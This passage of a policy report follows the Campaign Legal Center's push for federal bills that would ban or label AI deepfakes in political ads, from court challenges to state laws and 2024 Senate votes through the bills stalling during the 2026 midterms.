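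Cohn accepted that this test would probably apply to AI labels, but doubted that the labels would pass. In his reading, the Court has approved disclosures that help prevent corruption or tell voters who is behind an ad. He thought the use of AI was no more relevant than the brand of camera, and cited *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), which held that a simple interest in giving voters more information cannot justify compelled statements. The camera comparison works for an ad that used AI to remove background noise, but not for one with a cloned voice, because voters would learn from the label that the person never spoke those words.

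The objection therefore depends on which uses of AI trigger the label. Chilson (2023), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration*, described an imaginary account manager making a campaign ad. She asks ChatGPT for script ideas, and her camera's algorithms keep faces in focus and steady the picture. Editors remove traffic noise, replace power lines with blue sky and erase bystanders. Other software translates the text and makes the actors appear to speak Hindi. Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, concluded that lawyers would struggle to certify any ad as free of AI. If every ad carried a label, viewers would learn nothing from it. Cohn added that labels everywhere would give cover to people making harmful fakes.

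This is a strong argument against the REAL Act, the bill that both men were discussing. Much of it doesn't apply to the AI Transparency Act, which leaves out text and minor edits, although the actors' new Hindi voices would probably still need a label. The erased bystanders are harder to judge because removing one stranger may not affect what viewers believe about an event, but removing the whole audience from a rival's rally would.

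Even a well-aimed label takes time from the ad. Czerniawski and Blackburn pointed out that some political ads last only ten seconds. The AI Transparency Act's four-second spoken statement would take up 40% of such an ad. This would most burden candidates and groups that can't afford longer spots. A more detailed disclaimer of the kind Potter described would give viewers more information but take even longer.

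### Court rulings on state laws

No court has ruled on the federal bills, but several have considered state laws with similar aims. California's AB 2839 banned election content that would falsely appear authentic and was likely to harm a candidate's chances or undermine confidence in the result. On August 29, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that the law violated the First Amendment. The plaintiffs included Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

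The court accepted CLC's first premise. It found that political deepfakes endanger election integrity and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, citing the Biden robocall among its evidence. California lost because it had not shown that less restrictive measures, such as fact-checking, public education and existing defamation law, would fail. The court also suggested narrower statutes, such as one limited to false information about when or where to vote, or one that allowed lawsuits only by candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech.

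The Protect Elections Act avoids several of California's mistakes. It lets only the candidate involved sue, whereas California let any recipient of a deepfake do so. It exempts satire without requiring a label. It also bans flattering deepfakes as well as damaging ones, which matters because the California court found that punishing only damaging content discriminated by viewpoint. But because the bill doesn't require damage, it is less like defamation law, and the court also faulted California for going beyond defamation. The bill also restricts speech because of its content and treats broadcasters more leniently than other speakers, both of which troubled the court in California's law.

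The ruling also suggests that label requirements are open to challenge. California required satirists to state that their work was manipulated, in text so large that it could fill the screen. The court held that this would "kill the joke", and that strict scrutiny applies even to transparency rules if they compel non-commercial speech. The court's position is less favourable to labels than Cohn's. The AI Transparency Act covers only paid ads, which brings it closer to the rules upheld in *Citizens United*, but it has no exception for parody. Its supporters would have to persuade another court to treat its label as an ordinary campaign disclaimer.

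The injunction protects only the named plaintiffs, and a district court's decision does not bind other courts. California appealed in September 2025, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running account by Kohls's lawyers. The arguments in that account concern a companion law, AB 2655, which regulates online platforms.

Two later decisions also went against the states. On January 30, 2026, a federal judge struck down Hawaii's Act 191, which prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing voting behaviour (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). She found that the law discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). In September 2026, another judge found that Montana's law, which requires disclaimers on negative political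 ads with AI content, was likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). Montana therefore could not stop the committee behind the pride-flag mailers from using AI ads in that year's election (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). The AI Transparency Act would at least avoid singling out negative ads, because it also covers messages that support a candidate.

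Minnesota's ban has survived so far, but only because the courts have not decided whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake shortly before an election without the depicted person's consent, if the sender intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged it with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without a label. On February 9, 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law, in an opinion excerpted at length in the Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The court held that Kohls could not sue because no reasonable person would mistake a video labelled as parody for fact, so the law did not cover his work. Franson could sue, but she had waited 16 months after the law passed to challenge it, and she had voted for it.

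The court later declined to rehear the case, which is now on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X Corp., according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). In December 2025, a judge dismissed X's claim that a federal law protecting online platforms overrides the ban. She ruled that X lacked standing to bring it, FindLaw reported, and X's First Amendment claim remained on hold. The first judge to decide the First Amendment question, in either case, will have to address a 2014 decision in which the same appeals court struck down Minnesota's earlier law against false claims about ballot questions.

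The Minnesota decision partly helps CLC. Czerniawski and Blackburn had argued that "reasonable person" tests make speech laws unconstitutional, but in this case the test narrowed the law so that it didn't cover a labelled parody. The same reasoning makes it harder for CLC to defend having both a ban and labels. If a label can stop a deepfake from deceiving people, a judge may decide that labelling is a less restrictive alternative and a ban is unnecessary. CLC's best reply is that people who commit fraud won't add labels, but that would justify a ban on unlabelled deepfakes more easily than a ban on all deceptive ones.

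### Evidence on deepfakes, labels and public support

Strict scrutiny also requires evidence of an actual problem. Cohn argued in 2023 that deepfakes had played no meaningful role in the 2020 election, and that partisan voters tend to distrust material that makes their own candidate look bad. The 2024 elections did not clearly prove him wrong, and the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in July 2025 that generative AI had only a limited effect on them. A small overall effect doesn't rule out serious harm in a particular race, and a candidate has an interest in stopping a false recording even if she would win anyway. But it does weaken any claim that deepfakes generally decide elections, a claim Potter was careful not to make.

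California offered expert evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters, lead some not to vote and spread too quickly for governments to correct. The court relied on the expert in finding that the state had a compelling interest. But it preferred the plaintiffs' evidence on whether corrections work, which covered Community Notes (X's system for letting users add context to posts) and the chatbot Grok. One of Minnesota's two experts on the weakness of counterspeech had used ChatGPT to help prepare a declaration that cited a nonexistent journal article, and the judge excluded the declaration.

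The case for labels rests on a different assumption, that they reduce belief in fabricated events without making viewers distrust accurate ads that used AI harmlessly or find unlabelled fakes more believable. Neither Potter's testimony nor CLC's letter cites an experiment on this. Cohn raised a similar worry about the ban, that voters who think deepfakes are illegal may be less alert to those from abroad, where American law is hard to enforce.

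The Campaign Legal Center letter cites a University of Maryland survey from March 2024, in which 83% of registered voters favoured clear labels on AI deepfakes and 84% favoured prohibiting them in political ads. If the same people answered both questions, at least 67% supported both measures, so CLC's combination was probably popular too. That could reassure senators who feared a backlash from voters, but it has little bearing on the constitutional dispute, since the First Amendment protects speech that majorities would like to ban. The figures also concern deepfakes, while the AI Transparency Act would require labels on many ads that deceive nobody, and support for labelling those could be lower.

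## What did the Campaign Legal Center do to get the bills passed, and what became of them?

CLC did most of its known lobbying for the bills in 2024, when they came closest to a full Senate vote. Democratic senators Amy Klobuchar and Chris Coons and Republican senators Josh Hawley and Susan Collins had introduced the Protect Elections Act two weeks before Potter testified, as Hawley's office announced in *Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2023). Klobuchar, who chaired the Rules Committee, introduced the AI Transparency Act on March 6, 2024, with Republican Lisa Murkowski as co-sponsor.

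CLC emphasised this mix of sponsors when it publicly endorsed the two bills, calling them "a rare chance to strengthen our democracy on a bipartisan basis" (Campaign Legal Center, 2024). In his letter of May 13, Potter also supported the bill on guidelines for election offices and urged the committee to approve all three with a strong bipartisan vote (Campaign Legal Center, *CLC Letter of Support for Senate Markup of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, 2024). The next day, CLC publicised the letter with a statement in which Potter called the bills "a constitutionally grounded response" to the risk that AI would deceive voters.

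### The committee votes of May 15, 2024

The committee approved the ban and the labelling bill, each by 9 votes to 2, and the guidelines bill by 11 to 0, according to Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* (2024). The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) confirms that the committee sent all three to the full Senate with amendments, though it gives no vote counts.

Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* explains that the official 9–2 counts leave out some absent Republicans who voted no by proxy, so the votes were closer than the counts show. No Republican on the committee voted for either bill, though both had Republican sponsors elsewhere in the Senate. CLC got a bipartisan vote only for the voluntary guidelines.

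Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, called the ban and the labelling bill "over-inclusive". She said the ban would restrict unpaid political speech, which federal campaign finance law had never done in its 50-year history (Feiner, 2024). The bill would indeed cover some unpaid posts. Fischer also wanted to leave the matter to the states, but this argument was weaker because the bills concerned federal elections, for which FECA already sets national rules.

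The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, objected that the bills would "tamper" with a "well-developed legal regime" for taking down false ads and create definitions that went well beyond deepfakes. His opposition mattered because the bills would probably need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, according to The Hill's *Election-related AI bills test bipartisan support for regulation* (2024). Democrats and their independent allies held 51 seats, so they needed nine Republicans.

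After the committee vote, CLC signed a joint letter asking McConnell and the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, for a quick floor vote on all three bills. Public Citizen's *50+ Groups Sign Letter Urging Senate Leadership to Act on Deepfakes* (2024) lists the other signatories, including the AFL-CIO, the NAACP, MoveOn and the League of Women Voters. The groups warned that deepfakes could decide close elections and let candidates dismiss real recordings as fake. Many of the signatories were unions and progressive organisations, so the letter showed broad support for the bills on the left but probably did little to win over the Republicans needed to pass them.

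### The Senate floor, July 31, 2024

Klobuchar then tried to pass the two contested bills by unanimous consent. This procedure saves days of floor time because the Senate passes the bill without debate or a recorded vote, but any senator can block it by objecting.

She began with the ban, which she said was for "the worst of the worst". According to the Congressional Record (2024), she said Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted it to survive a constitutional challenge, with exceptions for satire and news reporting. She listed its supporters: more than 40 national security experts and current or former officials, the companies OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce, and Potter, whom she introduced as a former Republican chairman of the FEC. She also pointed out that 18 states, including conservative ones such as Mississippi and Florida, had already passed laws on AI in elections.

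Fischer objected, saying she shared the concern about deepfakes but that this bill was no solution. In her view, it recycled parts of the For the People Act, a Democratic overhaul of election law that had failed in the Senate in 2021. She called the bill overly broad and said it would prohibit ads made with common image and video editing programs. She also thought its vague terms would discourage protected speech.

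Klobuchar replied that Hawley would never have put his name to a radical or overly broad bill. She said that the Biden robocall was just the beginning, since the general election campaign had not yet started, and repeated that the bill was narrowly tailored. Her reply did not answer the complaint about vague terms, because a court could not use Hawley's reputation to interpret them. But Fischer had overstated the bill's reach, since using an editing program would violate the ban only if the result was deceptive.

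Klobuchar then asked for consent to pass the labelling bill. She argued that it would complement the ban by covering parodies, citing the video with Kamala Harris's cloned voice that Elon Musk had shared the previous weekend. She said people who watched only a few sentences of it might think they were hearing Harris. The example was weak, because the bill might not have required a label on Musk's unpaid post. Her stronger arguments were that the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws, and that the sponsors had exempted minor edits in response to criticism at the 2023 hearing.

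Fischer objected again, this time saying that the bill echoed the Honest Ads Act, which would have extended disclaimer rules to online ads, and the DISCLOSE Act, which would have made political groups reveal more of their donors. She said those bills had failed because they placed new federal burdens on free speech, and that adding a definition of AI did not solve the problem. She added that she would welcome a thoughtful proposal on deepfakes. The comparison with the Honest Ads Act was fair, since both bills add to what an ad must disclose and CLC had supported both. The comparison with the DISCLOSE Act was weaker, because an AI label does not identify donors.

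Klobuchar did not respond to the comparison. She said fewer than 100 days remained before the election, witnesses from both parties had agreed AI was a threat, and online platforms needed a federal law they could point to when acting against fakes. Before Fischer's second objection, she had said she was "still hopeful" that the two could agree on at least a disclaimer requirement in the autumn.

### How the bills expired

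Fischer's objections ended only that day's attempt to pass the bills. Schumer, who had urged senators to pass both bills "without delay", could still have brought them up under the normal procedure, but would have needed the same nine Republican votes. The full Senate never voted on either bill.

Even if the bills had passed the Senate, the House might have blocked them. In September, shortly before Congress's election break, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said he wanted Congress to take a hands-off approach to AI for the time being (Capital News Service, 2024).

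That same week, the FEC refused to open a rulemaking, and Democrats Adam Schiff and Derek Kilmer and Republicans Brian Fitzpatrick and Lori Chavez-DeRemer introduced the AI Ads Act in the House. The announcement from Chavez-DeRemer's office, *Chavez-DeRemer, Colleagues Introduce Landmark Bipartisan Bill to Combat Fraudulent AI Campaign Ads* (2024), describes the bill as putting the FEC's own bipartisan recommendations into law. The bill had almost no chance of passing before the election because so little of the session was left.

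In the weeks before the election, Saurav Ghosh, CLC's director of federal campaign finance reform, published an article in The Hill calling for new federal laws by November. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Op-Ed Urges Congress* quotes his main argument, that voters had always had to see through political spin but would now also have to work out whether what they saw and heard was real. Many, he wrote, might simply "tune out and turn away".

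Bills that have not become law expire at the end of each two-year Congress. All the AI election bills of 2023 and 2024 lapsed on January 3, 2025, including the guidelines bill that the Rules Committee had approved unanimously. The committee's approval also lapsed, so the sponsors had to start again.

### The bills in 2025 and 2026

Republicans won control of the Senate in the 2024 elections, and McConnell, who had opposed the ban, replaced Klobuchar as chair of the Rules Committee. The senators who wanted the ban now needed him to give it a hearing.

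Klobuchar, Hawley, Coons and Collins, joined by Michael Bennet, a Democrat, reintroduced the bill on March 31, 2025 (Sen. Susan Collins's office, *Senator Collins, Bipartisan Group Introduce Bill to Ban Deceptive AI-Generated Content*). They presented it publicly on April 10 (Axios, 2025). The Senate referred the bill to the Rules Committee on the day it was introduced and had recorded no further action as of June 2026.

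The other bills returned only in late July 2026, about three months before the midterm elections. Representative Joe Morelle introduced the AI Transparency Act in the House on July 23. Schiff, by then a senator, introduced the AI Ads Act on July 27, and Representative Ro Khanna introduced the House version on July 30. CLC's known role in this second round is smaller than in 2024 and consists mainly of supporting the AI Ads Act.

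| | Main sponsors, 2023–2024 | Result | Main sponsors, 2025–2026 | Last known action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections Act | Senate: Klobuchar, Coons (D); Hawley, Collins (R). House: Kilmer (D); Tony Gonzales (R) | Approved in Senate committee; Fischer objected on the floor | Senate: Klobuchar, Coons, Bennet (D); Hawley, Collins (R). House: Julie Johnson (D) | Senate bill sent to committee, March 31, 2025; House bill introduced |
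| AI Transparency Act | Senate: Klobuchar (D); Murkowski (R) | Approved in Senate committee; Fischer objected on the floor | House: Morelle (D) | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
| AI Ads Act | House: Schiff, Kilmer (D); Fitzpatrick, Chavez-DeRemer (R) | Introduced in September 2024; no vote | Senate: Schiff (D). House: Khanna (D) | Introduced July 27 and 30, 2026 |

Only the ban kept prominent Republican sponsors. Democrats led the reintroduction of the other two bills, both of which had Republican co-sponsors in 2024. One reason is that Chavez-DeRemer lost her seat in November 2024.

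On August 3, 2026, the law firm Steptoe still listed all of these bills as merely "Introduced" in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), along with Merkley's FAIR Elections Act. None had become law by early December. (The tracker also includes a newer bill called the REAL Act, but it would make federal officials label AI content in their own publications and has nothing to do with campaign ads.)

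Congress did pass a law on other deepfakes in the same period. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. In January 2026, the Senate also passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Senators were evidently willing to regulate deepfakes, which suggests the election bills stalled because they dealt with political speech.

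### The 2026 midterms without a federal rule

Campaigns and political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, according to an article from the journalism institute Poynter summarised in Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The figure covers the cost of showing the ads to voters. The ratio is so large mainly because 2024 spending was close to zero.

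By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, according to its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). By October 11 the total was 220 ads and more than $137 million in spending, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Over 70% of the 220 ads did not disclose their use of AI, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

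The researchers counted everything from an AI-made handshake used in place of stock footage to a fabricated likeness of a candidate, so that percentage doesn't measure deception. The ads ran in 34 states, according to *$137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Ads Ahead of Midterms* (Gil, 2026), and some were for state offices that the federal bills would not cover. Still, the AI Transparency Act would have required a label on many of the ads in federal races, including the harmless ones, because its exemption applies only to minor alterations.

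One ad in the Texas Senate race is closer to what CLC wanted to stop. Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico said the campaign was lying about him. The Protect Elections Act would have let him ask a federal court to stop the ad, though Paxton's lawyers would surely have cited the crayon to argue that it was satire. The AI Transparency Act would have allowed the ad if it carried a label.

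Republican campaigns and committees were responsible for 81% of the ads in the October count and 88% of the spending. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, attributed this to Republican voters' more favourable view of AI, while Gil reported that Democrats were more worried about a backlash. A federal labelling requirement would now affect Republican advertising much more than Democratic advertising, which could make Republican sponsors for the bills harder to recruit than in 2024. Ridout's own concern, like Potter's and Ghosh's, was that voters would stop believing anything.

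State laws did not fill the gap, even for state races. New York requires political ads to disclose their use of AI. Yet Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran a video in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park and make themselves look bad. The video named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor in small text but did not mention AI, according to Goldin's *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In August, the state Democratic Party filed a complaint with the Board of Elections, which the law depends on for enforcement.

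For the AI Transparency Act, that agency would be the FEC. Even if the Senate restores the FEC's quorum in December, the commission will have only four members, and it needs all four votes to make a rule or pursue a violation, so a single commissioner could block either.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the bills will expire again unless they become law before then. The Senate could still pass one by unanimous consent in December, but a single objection would block it, as one did in 2024. After January 3, supporters would have to introduce new bills and take them through committee.
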